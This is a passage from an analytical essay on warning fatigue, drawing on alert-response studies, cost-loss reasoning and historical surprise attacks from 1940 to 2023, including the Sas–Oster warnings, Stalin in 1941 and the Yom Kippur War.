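Even so, Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that between 8 and 15 percent of the casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding to alerts as they did at first. They also estimate that if no one had moved after alerts, there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties, equal to 45 percent of the number recorded. If people would have sheltered a little even without alerts, the figure is 1,269, or 35 percent. These estimates depend on a link between movement and casualties that the researchers measured early in the war.

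Responses also recovered when the danger seemed closer. On days when the government added a nationwide warning based on credible intelligence, people moved about 50 percent more than after comparable alerts without one. Many of those days fell around national holidays, when Ukrainians may have expected attacks anyway, so the extra warning may not explain the whole increase. People whose phones were 275 kilometres nearer the front responded almost twice as strongly. In The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens*, an Israeli military official says that some people leave shelters early or keep driving through alerts, but become careful again after a hit close by.

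In October 2024 Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people, who had lived through a year of almost daily missile alerts. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 Israelis shortly afterwards for *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. Most said they were still willing to follow earthquake alerts, but they were less forgiving of a false earthquake alert than of a false missile alert. Their answers suggest that a year of sirens had not made them give up on warnings in general. However, the survey followed a single false alert, and by the arithmetic above, one failure should not change opinion much.

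*Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS evacuation* (Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues, 2026) examines text-message evacuation alerts in Chile. Phone connections in the warned areas fell by 80 percent within an hour and a half of the first alerts, and later messages had less and less effect. We would expect later messages to have less effect even if people obeyed every alert, because few people remain to evacuate once most have left, so the weaker response is not by itself evidence of fatigue.

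### Tests of remedies

One response to false alarms is to warn only at higher probabilities. Another is to keep the threshold the same and tell people the odds. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, compared the two in an experiment later published in a journal as LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*.

Students played the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so under the cost-loss rule they should salt whenever the chance of freezing was 20 percent or more. A computer advised each student whether to salt, recommending it once the chance of freezing reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the student. About half the students also saw the chance of freezing. The table gives the results for the 354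 students analyzed, with costs calculated from the chance of freezing so that luck doesn't affect them.

| Computer advised salt at | Share of that advice that was false | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| **20%** | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| **30%** | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| **40%** | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

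A student who always followed the 20 percent advice would have paid $920 a night. Students who received this advice without the odds paid $1,050. Adding the odds closed a little under half of that $130 gap and made students more likely to follow the advice. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no statistically reliable difference to costs, trust or compliance.

Lim and colleagues count this experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, but that is only partly right, because the students who received the most false alarms did worst on almost every measure. The experiment also covered a narrow range of false-alarm rates. Even the most cautious version of the computer was wrong more than half the time, so the results cannot show what would happen if false alarms were rare. In an earlier version of the experiment, students abandoned the computer's advice after only three nights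 on average.

Stating the odds can discourage people from acting on a low probability that still justifies action. In that earlier version, salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 17 percent. When the chance was between about 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. The low number seems to have wrongly reassured them. This weakness matters a great deal for strategic warning because most warnings of rare attacks fall in this range or below it. Teland's typical alarm was 15.5 percent likely to be real, which a minister could easily take to mean "probably nothing".

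One answer is to tell the minister both that the chance of an attack is 15 percent and that mobilising is worthwhile above 5 percent. LeClerc suggests comparing the odds with their normal level. Teland's service could say that an attack is almost eight times as likely as in an average month. Doctors have found that relative figures like this persuade people to act, but they can also make people overcautious.

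Explaining a false alarm afterwards takes even less effort, and it can protect trust, according to Mackie's briefing note for the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023). This is plausible because, without an explanation, people may assume that the warning was unjustified. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that did not develop, but 35 percent described a warning without good cause, and a few said that forecasters had lied. The National Weather Service had no regular way of telling people that a tornado warning had been false, or why. LeClerc also cites research in which drivers tolerated false alarms from in-car warning systems better when they could recognise the cause.

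The end of an alert is a natural time to give an explanation, because people are already listening for the all-clear. In a survey by the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute (2026), about two-thirds of Israelis said they stayed in their shelter until the official notice that the event was over.

Studies that directly test whether explanation helps are small. *VigiFlood* (2020) describes a computer game about flood alerts in France that puts players in a different role to change how they see the alerts. Before playing, about 18 percent said they would be less vigilant after a false alert. The share who said they would always stay vigilant rose from 59 percent before the game to 68 percent after it. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 34 people, which would mean an increase of only three people. The paper's better argument is that people should become more careful after a "false"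 alert, because heavy rain that causes no flood still soaks the ground and fills the rivers, making the next rain more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to an army that stays at the border after an apparent false alarm.

Warning fewer people each time helps against exhaustion as well as distrust. PreventionWeb's *Geo-targeting Performance of Wireless Emergency Alerts in Imminent Threat Scenarios* reports that aiming phone alerts at smaller areas can reduce how many people receive tornado warnings that do not concern them. The Israeli military narrowed its missile-warning areas for the same reason, according to the official in The Media Line's report. Such targeting has no close equivalent for a cabinet, but a government can put one exposed brigade on alert instead of the whole army.

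### From the public to a cabinet

People under air-raid alerts may hear several sirens a day, and they respond by going down to the cellar. A cabinet may receive only a handful of serious warnings of attack in ten years, and responding can mean calling up 50,000 people. Because of these differences, the four causes of fatigue apply to cabinets to different degrees.

Lost trust carries over best to intelligence warnings, since the calculation above does not depend on who receives the warning. But when warnings are few, earlier opinions of the source matter more. After three failures, a minister who began 90 percent sure that the source was good would still give its fourth warning about a 31 percent chance of being true, while a colleague who began at 50 percent would put it at 10.7 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same record, but if mobilising is worthwhile only above 20 percent,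 they will disagree about what to do. Unlike most people who hear a siren, they can ask the analysts what the new evidence is. They should do so, because three failures by a source that relied on troop movements are weak evidence about a warning that comes from an agent on the Marovian general staff.

Expense probably matters more to a cabinet than to the public. Teland's first mobilisation cost $200 million, so it was justified if the chance of attack was above 5 percent. Suppose a fourth call-up within two years would cost $500 million, because employers want compensation and units need rest. The threshold would then be 12.5 percent. If the warning came from a source that had failed three times, the chance of attack would be 10.7 percent, and the cabinet would be right not to mobilise. Neither the loss of trust nor the higher cost would have justified that decision alone. Unlike a tornado,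 an opponent can also see what a mobilisation costs and provoke another one.

The fear of looking foolish is probably stronger in a cabinet than in a household too, though the evidence is thin. A prime minister's false alarm is public, and the opposition will remember it. The tornado and air-raid studies can't be used to measure this fear, because the people in them had little reputation at stake.

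Habituation is the least likely of the four to affect ministers directly, because they see too few warnings of attack to get used to them. It is more likely among the analysts and duty officers who read reports of troop movements every day and decide which ones to pass on. They are in much the same position as people in a Ukrainian city in its sixth month of sirens, and if they stop reacting, a warning may never reach the cabinet.

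## Postponed attacks and disbelieved warnings in 1940 and 1941

Armies often attack later than they planned, so a warning that gives the right date when it is issued may later prove wrong. Grabo's *Strategic Warning*, an article on the timing of attacks, reports figures that Barton Whaley, a historian of military deception, gathered from wars between 1914 and 1968. Of 162 operations with a set date, about 44 percent started late, 5 percent early and 51 percent on schedule. Weather and unfinished preparations caused most of the delays. Bad weather delayed the German offensive at Verdun in 1916 nine times.

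On these figures, an attack will miss its date almost half the time even if a spy has copied the attack order exactly, and a government that prepared for it will seem to have had a false alarm. In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) checked whether false alerts of any kind were associated with surprise when the real attack came.

| False alerts before the attack | Attacks that achieved surprise | Attacks that did not | Share that achieved surprise |
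|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 85 | 58 | 59% |
| **One** | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| **Two or more** | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The last column does not show how likely a government is to be surprised after a false alert, although it looks like strong support for Aesop. Whaley set out to list every case he could find of strategic surprise or deception in those years, and found 68. He added 47 selected examples on a smaller scale and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception. Most of the attacks are therefore in the table because they surprised someone, and nearly all of them took place. If a country had three false alerts and its enemy then gave up, Whaley would have had no attack to count, even though the alerts did no harm.

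Comparing the two middle columns avoids part of this problem, because the result is not affected by how many attacks of each kind Whaley chose to include. False alerts came before 17 percent of the surprise attacks and 5 percent of the others. The comparison still depends on how thoroughly he looked for false alerts, however. He wrote detailed case studies only of the operations that involved surprise or deception, so he probably missed more false alerts among the 53 that involved neither.

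The number of separate cases is also smaller than it looks. Whaley names five attacks in which earlier warnings had been authentic and the enemy had merely put off the date. Hitler ordered all five, against Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, France and the Soviet Union. Whaley counted the invasions of the Netherlands, Belgium and France on 10 May 1940 as three cases because he held each victim responsible for its own mistake, but all three followed a single German plan and a single series of delays.

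Delay by itself made little difference to whether an attack achieved surprise. About 46 percent of the surprise attacks started late, compared with 41 percent of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. Five-sixths of the surprise attacks had no false alert on record, so most must have had other causes. Whaley's data are consistent with a cry-wolf effect in war, but they cannot show how large it is. The two best-known cases are more informative because the order of events is known almost day by day.

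### Hitler's moving date

Colonel Hans Oster was a senior officer in the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, and a determined enemy of the Nazis. According to the military history writer Stoddard, Oster hoped the army would overthrow Hitler if his planned offensive in the west failed. He therefore told his friend Major Bert Sas, the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, what he knew of the plan.

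Sas already had a good record. At the end of June 1939 he correctly told The Hague to expect a German attack on Poland in early September (Tigchelaar, 2005, *Majoor Sas en kolonel Oster*). On 9 October he told the Belgian embassy that the German general staff was studying a march through Belgium that would avoid the Netherlands. The ambassador could not tell whether the story was true or planted, but wrote to Brussels that it deserved serious attention either way (Vanwelkenhuyzen, 2021, *Long prologue catastrophe 10 mai 1940*). By 20 October Oster had learned that the Netherlands was also a target.

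On 7 November Oster told Sas that the attack would begin on the 12th. Sas took the night train to The Hague, and on the morning of the 8th he repeated the date to the prime minister, the foreign and defence ministers and the commander-in-chief, General Reynders. He raised two fingers and swore to it, but they told him they did not believe a word.

The date Sas had sworn to was correct when he heard it, but it had changed by the time he reached the meeting. On 7 November, after hearing reports on the weather and the railways, Hitler had postponed the attack by three days in an order signed by Keitel (1939), the head of the armed forces high command.

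Although the ministers had scoffed at Sas, the government cancelled all leave on 9 November and sent some 40,000 soldiers back to their units, according to *Alle verloven in Nederland ingetrokken* ("All leave in the Netherlands cancelled"), a short Dutch account of that day. The defence minister ordered the flooding of more than 5,000 hectares in front of the Grebbe Line, the main defensive position in the centre of the country. About 2,000 people had to leave their homes, and the state bought their cattle. A similar warning had come from a British source, which may have helped persuade the government to act. By the cost-loss rule, the response was sensible even for a cabinet that thought Sas was probably wrong, because recalling men on leave was a small burden compared with the possible loss of the country if he was right.

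The 12th passed quietly. Sas went back to Berlin the next day with his credibility, in Tigchelaar's judgment, at zero.

Hitler kept changing the date all winter. Orders from Keitel and his deputy, Alfred Jodl, moved the earliest possible day to 19 November, then to 22 and 26 November, 3, 9, 11 and 17 December, and 1 January, with instructions to arrange Christmas leave accordingly. The stated reason was usually the weather. Whaley lists 13 postponements in a row between 7 November and late January, and Grabo repeats a story that there were 29 in all. Under a timetable of 29 November, Hitler was to decide five days before an attack but could still stop it until 11 p.m. on the last night, so even a spy who learned of his decision could not have been sure the attack would go ahead.

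### What a failed date should have meant

Oster was telling the truth, but the Dutch could not know that, and some loss of trust was reasonable. Suppose they thought Sas's informant was equally likely to be genuine or a German plant. If a genuine informant's date passes without an attack 44 percent of the time and a plant's date always does, one such failure lowers the chance that the informant is genuine from 50 to about 31 percent. If each new failure counts as much as the first, three failures lower it to about 8 percent.

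But the later failures should have counted for much less, because one delay makes the next more likely. An army waiting for clear skies in November will probably still be waiting a week later. If each delay had been independent, with a 44 percent chance, 13 in a row would have happened about once in 43,000 tries. Anyone who treated the failures as separate tests would have become almost certain that Oster was a fraud.

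Oster also reported the postponements as he learned of them. A source who reports a postponement before the planned date has not made a failed prediction, though a source planted to deceive could do the same. But the corrections seem to have hurt Oster's credibility. Stoddard writes that the dates were believed less each time Sas reported that one had been dropped.

The evidence that did not depend on Oster pointed the other way. On 27 November, Keitel put off the attack until at least 9 December, but in the same order he told all mobile units to move forward at once to their transit quarters.

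Dutch disbelief also began before any date had failed. In the summer of 1939, when Sas reported that Germany was training parachutists, he was told that the Dutch would catch them on pitchforks. In September he mentioned that his informant had invited him to join a coup against Hitler, and some of the general staff began to think that the Germans were using him to spread confusion. Reynders was angry that Sas had gone directly to ministers, and telephoned the palace to stop him from seeing the queen. All this happened before 12 November passed without an attack, or within days of it, and the missed date confirmed an opinion that many of these people already held. The foreign minister, Eelco van Kleffens, was meanwhile committed to strict neutrality, which would have been very hard to defend if he had believed Sas's reports.

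They also judged Oster on more than his accuracy. Reynders's successor, General Winkelman, asked Sas over lunch who the source was. When Sas told him it was a senior German officer who hated Hitler, Winkelman said he thought the man was despicable.

### The papers from Mechelen

On 10 January 1940 the Belgians received a warning by accident, independently of Oster. Major Helmut Reinberger, a German paratroop officer, was carrying secret orders for the western offensive in a light aircraft, against the rules. The pilot got lost in cloud, accidentally cut the engine and came down near Mechelen-sur-Meuse in Belgium, beside a river that both men took for the Rhine. Reinberger tried twice to burn the papers, but the Belgians saved enough to learn the outline of the invasion and the details of its airborne part.

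That same day, Hitler had set the attack for 17 January. The Belgians put their forces on alert and told the British and French, who also went on alert. Reynders was sure the papers were a German trick, even after Sas sent word from Berlin that they were genuine.

On 13 January Hitler postponed the attack again, to the 20th, and later put it off until the spring. The weather is the only reason given in the written order. Whaley thinks uncertainty about what the Belgians had read also played a part. If he is right, the papers helped to delay the attack they described, but the surviving orders are not enough to show whether he is.

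The January alert became another apparent false alarm, and it did harm whether or not people believed the papers were genuine. Whaley's account is inconsistent about what they believed. In one passage the Belgians, French and British agree that the papers are a plant, and in another they come to accept them as the weeks pass. Anyone who thought the papers were a plant had a new reason to distrust the next warning, while anyone who thought they were real expected the plan they described. Hitler replaced that plan on 17 February with one that sent 44 divisions through the Ardennes, the wooded hills in the south of Belgium. The French had 12 mediocre divisions there because they thought tanks could not get through.

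### May 1940

In early April Oster warned Sas that Germany was about to invade Denmark and Norway. Sas told his Danish and Norwegian colleagues and sent a telegram to The Hague that he hoped would reach the British. Somebody mislaid it, and Van Kleffens never saw it. Germany invaded both countries on 9 April. Stoddard writes that the accurate warning raised Sas's standing in The Hague and Brussels. Tigchelaar says it improved little and that the Dutch ignored Sas's later reports.

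On 3 May Oster reported that the attack in the west would come within days. The Dutch received confirmation through the Vatican, where another of Oster's contacts had been passing on the same information. The Belgian ambassador there distrusted the contact because he thought anyone passing on such information must be either a traitor or a Nazi agent, which would have discredited a warning from any German.

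The Dutch had a week's warning that the attack was close, but Oster gave Sas the actual date, 10 May, only around midday on 9 May. Grabo writes that Oster gave a week's notice of the date, which cannot be quite right, because the date had not been set that early. Hitler had first chosen 5 May and then postponed the attack several times, and on 7 May Jodl ordered that from then on the day would be fixed only at noon on the day before. On the evening of 9 May, Oster went to headquarters to check that the attack was still going ahead, and Sas telephoned The Hague on an open line to say that it would come at daybreak. An officer there rang back to make sure, and German eavesdroppers heard the call.

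Dutch histories of the campaign contradict Grabo's further claim that the Dutch ignored the warnings and failed even to alert their forces. Whaley's list of alerts supports her, since it has Belgian, French and British alerts for 10 May but no Dutch one. But the Netherlands had mobilised its army in August 1939. Winkelman cancelled leave again on 7 May 1940, and during the night of 9 May his headquarters told units that disturbing reports were coming from the border and that they should be on their guard. Some details in Whaley's own account are also consistent with an alert army. German troops disguised in Dutch uniforms took the bridges at Gennep, but the defenders at Maastricht blew up theirs before the Germans could take them.

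So the Dutch did alert their forces, despite claims to the contrary, but they prepared for less than Sas had told them to expect. The government had banned joint planning with Belgium, France and Britain to avoid giving Hitler a pretext, and nobody could reverse that in one night. Taking his warning more seriously in May probably would not have saved the country. The Dutch staff college had concluded in 1935 that the army could not stop even a limited German attack, and the Netherlands surrendered on the fifth day.

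The Belgians, who had been through alerts in November and January, put their forces on general alert again. Grabo says the French disregarded repeated warnings from their own intelligence service, including a firm one on 9 May, but Whaley lists them among those who went on alert. The place of the attack mattered more to France than the date, because the French army had its weakest divisions opposite the main German attack and could not have moved them overnight, even if its commanders had believed the warning immediately.

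Belgium responded at least as readily as the Netherlands, although Whaley records two earlier Belgian alerts and only one Dutch one. This is slight evidence that each government's response depended on whom it trusted and what it already expected, rather than on how far earlier alerts had worn out its army. But Whaley evidently missed at least one Dutch alert, and three countries are too few to prove much.

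### The warnings to Stalin

In 1941 the Soviet Union received dozens of warnings of a German attack, many of which gave dates. The early dates had a real basis, since Hitler's directive of December 1940 required preparations to be complete by 15 May 1941. In late March he decided to invade Yugoslavia first and postpone the Soviet campaign, and at the end of April he settled on 22 June.

Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo who worked as a German journalist and was trusted by the German ambassador, learned of these changes late and at second hand. In May he reported that war might begin at the end of the month, but that the danger might also pass for that year. Around the beginning of June he expected war in the middle of the month, and in mid-June he reported a delay until the end of June. A famous telegram in which he names 22 June is probably a later invention. The correct date was nevertheless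 circulating in Berlin. Louis Lochner, the Associated Press bureau chief there, wrote afterwards that a reliable informant had told him in late May to expect the invasion at 3 a.m. on the fourth Sunday in June, which was the 22nd.

By the middle of June, Stalin had seen several predicted attack dates pass. Whaley thinks this unfairly damaged the reputations of excellent sources, including Sorge and Oster, just before they gave their final warnings. Stalin's response to a report he received on 17 June fits this view. The report came from an agent on the staff of the German air force, whose network had earlier predicted an attack in the spring. Stalin wrote an obscene note on it and called the agent a "disinformer".

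Warning fatigue cannot explain the disbelief that came before any predicted date had passed without an attack. On 20 March the head of Soviet military intelligence, General Filipp Golikov, sent Stalin a summary of reports that put the attack between 15 May and 15 June, at least eight weeks away. He advised that Germany would most probably attack only after it had beaten Britain or made peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

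Stalin distrusted British warnings because of Britain's motives more than anyone's record of accuracy. Britain was fighting Germany almost alone and would benefit greatly if the Soviet Union joined the war. Churchill's warning to Stalin in April was true, but Stalin would have expected the same message if it had been false. His suspicion grew in May, when Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Scotland, and Stalin wondered whether the British and Germans were making a deal. He also feared that a British trick or an overeager German general might start a war that Hitler did not want, so putting the border troops on alert seemed dangerous.

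Stalin also seems to have expected Hitler to demand something first, perhaps grain, oil or territory, and to attack only if refused. Hitler had made demands on Czechoslovakia and Poland before moving against them, but Germany had invaded the Netherlands in 1940 without declaring war. Whaley's later book, *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), argues that German deception encouraged the belief in a coming ultimatum. Germany also offered innocent explanations for its troops in the east. Under a directive of February 1941, German commanders were to explain the build-up, once they could no longer hide it, as training for an invasion of Britain.

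The expectation of an ultimatum did more harm than lost trust could have done. If Stalin had only stopped trusting Sorge, a count of German divisions from another source could still have alarmed him. But if the divisions were there to back up a demand, a higher count meant only a larger demand. Stalin could accept almost all of the evidence about the build-up and still believe he would have time to negotiate.

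His actions suggest that he accepted much of it. In May and June he moved several armies towards the west and called up about 800,000 reservists under the cover of training. But he refused to bring the troops on the border to full combat readiness. Shortly after midnight on 22 June, Moscow warned the frontier districts of a possible attack that day or the next and told them not to respond to provocations. Many units had not received the order when the bombing began. Several predicted dates had passed without an attack, which probably made it easier for Stalin to dismiss the last reports. But he had formed his idea of how the war would start before the first of those dates passed, and that idea explains more of what he did.

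### Hawaii

American forces in Hawaii went on alert three times in the year and a half before Pearl Harbor, as Roberta Wohlstetter recounts in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). In June 1940 Washington ordered the army there to prepare for a possible raid from across the Pacific, and soldiers manned their guns for weeks. Lesser alerts followed in July and October 1941. No attack followed any of these alerts, and the war warning of 27 November 1941 could look like another false alarm.

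Past false alarms had their clearest effect in the last hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Early on 7 December the destroyer *Ward* reported that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour entrance. Admiral Kimmel waited for confirmation because so many earlier submarine reports had been mistaken. The Americans had also stopped hearing Japan's carriers in July, which may have misled them later. Whaley notes that the carriers had switched to short-range radio, which the Americans could not pick up. When the carriers fell silent again in November, American analysts thought they were still in home waters.

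But the previous alerts explain little about why hardly anyone was watching for an air attack on Hawaii. A better explanation is that the Navy believed Japan would strike Malaya instead. The Americans expected war but were wrong about how it would begin, as had happened in France and, to some extent, in Moscow.

### Whether before when

Grabo concludes from cases like these that analysts should judge separately whether an enemy is preparing to attack and when it will attack. She thinks they have a good and sometimes excellent chance of being right about whether it is preparing. Analysts can be less confident that preparations are complete, less confident still about when preparations will be complete, and least confident about the day of the attack.

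This order follows from what an observer can see. An army needs weeks or months to move divisions and supplies to a border, and can rarely hide all of it. It can issue ammunition and send the final orders in a few hours, with little visible activity. Once the troops are in place, the commander can change the date more easily than any other part of the plan. Evidence may therefore decrease just before an attack, and Grabo warns that analysts who expect a last burst of clear signs will find the lull reassuring.

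The Japanese army in Manchuria made roughly the judgment Grabo recommends. It watched Soviet forces build up for about seven months and decided that the Soviet Union would attack. By July 1945 it had concluded that the Soviet forces would be ready at any time after 1 August, but it never predicted a specific date for the attack. The attack came on the night of 8 August with no immediate warning. Grabo thinks the Japanese troops were almost certainly on high alert by then.

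A commander can fairly object that a warning without a date is not enough to work with. Soldiers cannot sleep beside their guns for seven months, and a farmer whose fields are flooded will want to know for how long. The cost-loss rule shows how much a date is worth. Suppose Teland's $200 million pays for one month of mobilisation, so the 5 percent threshold applies to each month separately. A 60 percent chance of attack, spread evenly over a year, is 5 percent a month. Even if Teland's service were right that an attack was more likely than not, the cabinet would have no clear reason to mobilise in any given month. If the whole 60 percent fell in one known month, the expected benefit of mobilising for that month would be 12 times the cost.

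Readers come to doubt undated warnings too. In a later case that Grabo describes, American analysts forecast an offensive in Laos for eight weeks running, then dropped the forecast because readers had begun to doubt it. The offensive came about three months later. An undated warning also can't be proved wrong by the passing of a particular date, which protects bad analysts as well as good ones. It needs some other test, such as a statement of which troop withdrawals would lead the service to cancel it.

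Leaving the date out of a warning altogether is therefore too strict. An intelligence service can report the date as part of the enemy's current plan, give its own estimate of the threat separately, and say how often such plans are delayed. Commanders can then keep up precautions that take little effort for as long as the enemy's troops stay in place, and save the exhausting ones for the days when an attack seems most likely. They should not stand down just because the reported date has not arrived, since seven of the eight attacks in Whaley's collection that came early achieved surprise.

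Sas could have told the ministers in The Hague that Hitler had ordered an attack for Sunday, 12 November, but might cancel it as late as the night before, and that the danger would last as long as the German divisions stayed in place. The ministers might not have believed that either, but the lack of an attack that Sunday would not have proved him wrong.

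## Unneeded alerts before later surprises, from Korea to Israel

Histories of surprise attacks often mention an earlier alert that came to nothing. That alert helped cause the surprise only if someone responded less to the later warning because of it. Three of Grabo's Cold War cases meet this test to different degrees. The surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023 can be examined more closely because inquiries and memoirs have made much more of the record public.

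### Korea, Czechoslovakia and Laos

After a year of monthly reports that named a date for a North Korean attack, American analysts gave the June 1950 report no more credence than the others. Grabo calls this partly a cry-wolf effect, but adds that they had no reason to give it more. She is right, because a report that arrives every month is not evidence about any particular month. The main problem was that American agencies thought an invasion unlikely and so collected little intelligence on North Korea. They assumed the troop movements they noticed were exercises.

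American attention to the Soviet threat to Czechoslovakia in 1968 peaked about three weeks before the invasion. The main Soviet and allied units were largely in place by 1 August, and American intelligence then made its firmest judgment, that they were ready to invade if Soviet leaders thought it necessary. The Soviet Union then reached a shaky political agreement with the Czechoslovak government. American assessments almost immediately put less stress on the threat, although more Soviet units were still moving into Poland. The invasion on the night of 20 August achieved tactical surprise.

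Grabo describes a psychological letdown, but the agreement was also evidence that Moscow might hold back. Analysts had good reason to lower the odds of an invasion when they heard of the agreement, and equally good reason to raise them again as the reinforcements arrived, but they seem only to have lowered them. They had said only that the Soviet Union could invade, so they had not made a failed prediction that anyone could hold against them.

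Laos provides the clearest evidence that readers can tire of a correct warning. From the first week of October 1969, American analysts predicted in the Watch Report that North Vietnam would launch a major offensive on the Plain of Jars in northern Laos. Later issues added that the attack would come once the North Vietnamese had solved their supply problems. After eight weeks, the analysts dropped the forecast because readers doubted it, although they still believed it themselves. They renewed it in mid-January 1970, when preparations intensified, and the offensive began in mid-February.

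Because of warning fatigue, readers therefore went without a sound warning for about six weeks, but they received it again a month before the attack. When a similar build-up began in October 1971, the analysts mostly avoided calling an attack imminent. The attack came in mid-December with almost no tactical warning, and within days it drove the government's forces off the plain.

### The spring alert of 1973

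Israel had held Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since the Six-Day War of 1967. In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May to win it back. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, began preparing the army for war in a redeployment called Blue-White. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, disagreed, saying the Arab states would not go to war because they knew they were not ready.

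Soon afterwards the Egyptian army stood down. Insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, according to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), and neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge him after that.

Preparing an army for war is expensive, and Zeira thought intelligence officers should spare the country such burdens. The Jewish Chronicle quotes him telling a colleague that their job was to "safeguard the nation's nerves" and not to undermine the economy. If he let these concerns affect his estimates, he was making a decision that belonged to the cabinet.

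The alert probably did more harm by raising Zeira's standing than by costing money. He had doubted the threat, and when no attack came, his judgment carried more weight in assessing later warnings.

One quiet May did not justify so much deference. Suppose Elazar had put the chance that Egypt would attack that month at 50 percent, Zeira had put it at 10 percent, and a minister trusted their judgment equally. After a month without war, by Bayes' rule, the minister's confidence that Zeira is the better judge should rise from 50 to 64 percent. But attacks often come later than planned, as 44 percent did in Whaley's collection. If the two estimates were of the chance that Egypt had planned an attack for May, and planned attacks slip that often, the minister's confidence should rise only to 57 percent.

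### False, postponed or deterred

Blue-White looked like a false alarm until after the October war, when it emerged that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had intended to attack in May. He had agreed to wait because his ally, President Hafez al-Assad of Syria, needed a few months to absorb new Soviet tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. On this account, Zeira was right about May for the wrong reason. He was partly right about readiness, since Syria was not ready, but that was a reason to expect more danger in the autumn, when the new weapons would be in service.

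Blue-White may also have deterred Sadat. Egypt was the weaker side and needed surprise, which it could hardly expect against an army preparing for war. Historians would need evidence that Egyptian commanders noticed the Israeli preparations and advised waiting because of them to establish that the alert deterred him. Assad's request alone is enough to explain the delay. Both may have mattered, since Sadat would have found it easier to grant an ally's request while Israel was on guard.

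That summer, Israeli leaders did not know about Assad's request. If they had, the quiet in May would have been a reason to trust Zeira less.

### October 1973

Egypt had held a yearly exercise called Tahrir near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s. According to Copple, one aim was to get Israeli intelligence used to the surge of troops. In 1973 Egypt announced manoeuvres for 1 to 7 October and called up four divisions of reservists. Copple writes that the call-up would have been a significant warning at any other time of year. On 4 October, Egypt appeared to release 20,000 of the reservists.

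Egypt's exercises could mislead Israeli analysts even if Israel had never mobilised in response to one. After several years of them, an analyst would reasonably expect troops massing at the canal in autumn to be training. The exercises made quiet months harder to tell from months when an attack was coming, which in signal detection theory means a lower d′.

Israel still had plenty of other warnings, including 11 from foreign intelligence sources in September. On 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly to tell Prime Minister Golda Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. On the night of 5 October, an Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the two countries would attack at sunset the next day, and Zeira conceded only after that warning.

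Elazar still responded to warnings. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira rated war extremely unlikely. Shmuel Even's INSS article *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* faults both Elazar and Dayan for overestimating how well the regular army could hold out until the reserves arrived.

The next morning Elazar asked for a larger mobilisation than Dayan wanted, and for a pre-emptive air strike. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Meir backed Elazar on mobilisation but in effect decided against the strike because she expected to need American support. The attack began at 1:50 p.m., hours before sunset.

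If Blue-White made Israel slower to mobilise, it probably did so before 5 October, while there was still time for an orderly call-up of the reserves. Ordering one then would have meant Elazar and Dayan overriding the man who had apparently been right in May. Apart from Blue-White, they were also cautious because they feared that a full mobilisation would escalate the crisis.

Israeli intelligence also had a fixed belief, known as "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to prevent Israeli counterattacks deep inside Egypt. Zeira therefore watched Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign and thought the air force could not be ready before the winter. Egyptian planners also doubted that their aircraft could get through Israel's defences, so they decided to send ground forces across the canal first.

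The Concept explains more of the surprise than Blue-White does. Even before the alert, Zeira thought Egypt was not ready for war, so the alert cannot have given him the idea. A postwar military investigation, cited by BESA Center (2020), found that Egypt and Syria had also fed Israel false information about how much they feared Israel, because they knew that Israeli analysts gave great weight to that fear.

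American intelligence also missed the attack, although the United States had not been through Blue-White. But the American and Israeli mistakes were linked. According to a US Department of Defense history, defense secretary James Schlesinger said that the United States had disregarded good intelligence partly because the Israelis gave assurances that the Arabs "wouldn't dare attack".

Blue-White probably made the Concept harder to challenge. Dayan and Elazar had prepared for war in the spring against Zeira's advice, but in the autumn they took only limited steps until the morning of the attack. They may have lost confidence after May, or the yearly exercise may have reassured them by providing a harmless explanation for the troops at the canal.

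### Alarms before October 2023

On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, broke into southern Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The Israeli military and the Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, published findings from their own inquiries in early 2025.

Military intelligence warned of possible danger from Gaza in April 2023. Nothing happened, and people came to see the warning as a false alarm and a waste of resources. Some intelligence officers told The Jerusalem Post that this was one reason they did not take later warnings of an invasion seriously.

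*'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* (Ilnai, 2024) describes what may be the same episode. One night in 2023 the commander of the Gaza Division, Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, put his whole sector on high alert. Special forces lay in ambush, with helicopters and drones in the air, but no attack came. A few months later, on the night of 6 October, he did not raise the alert level.

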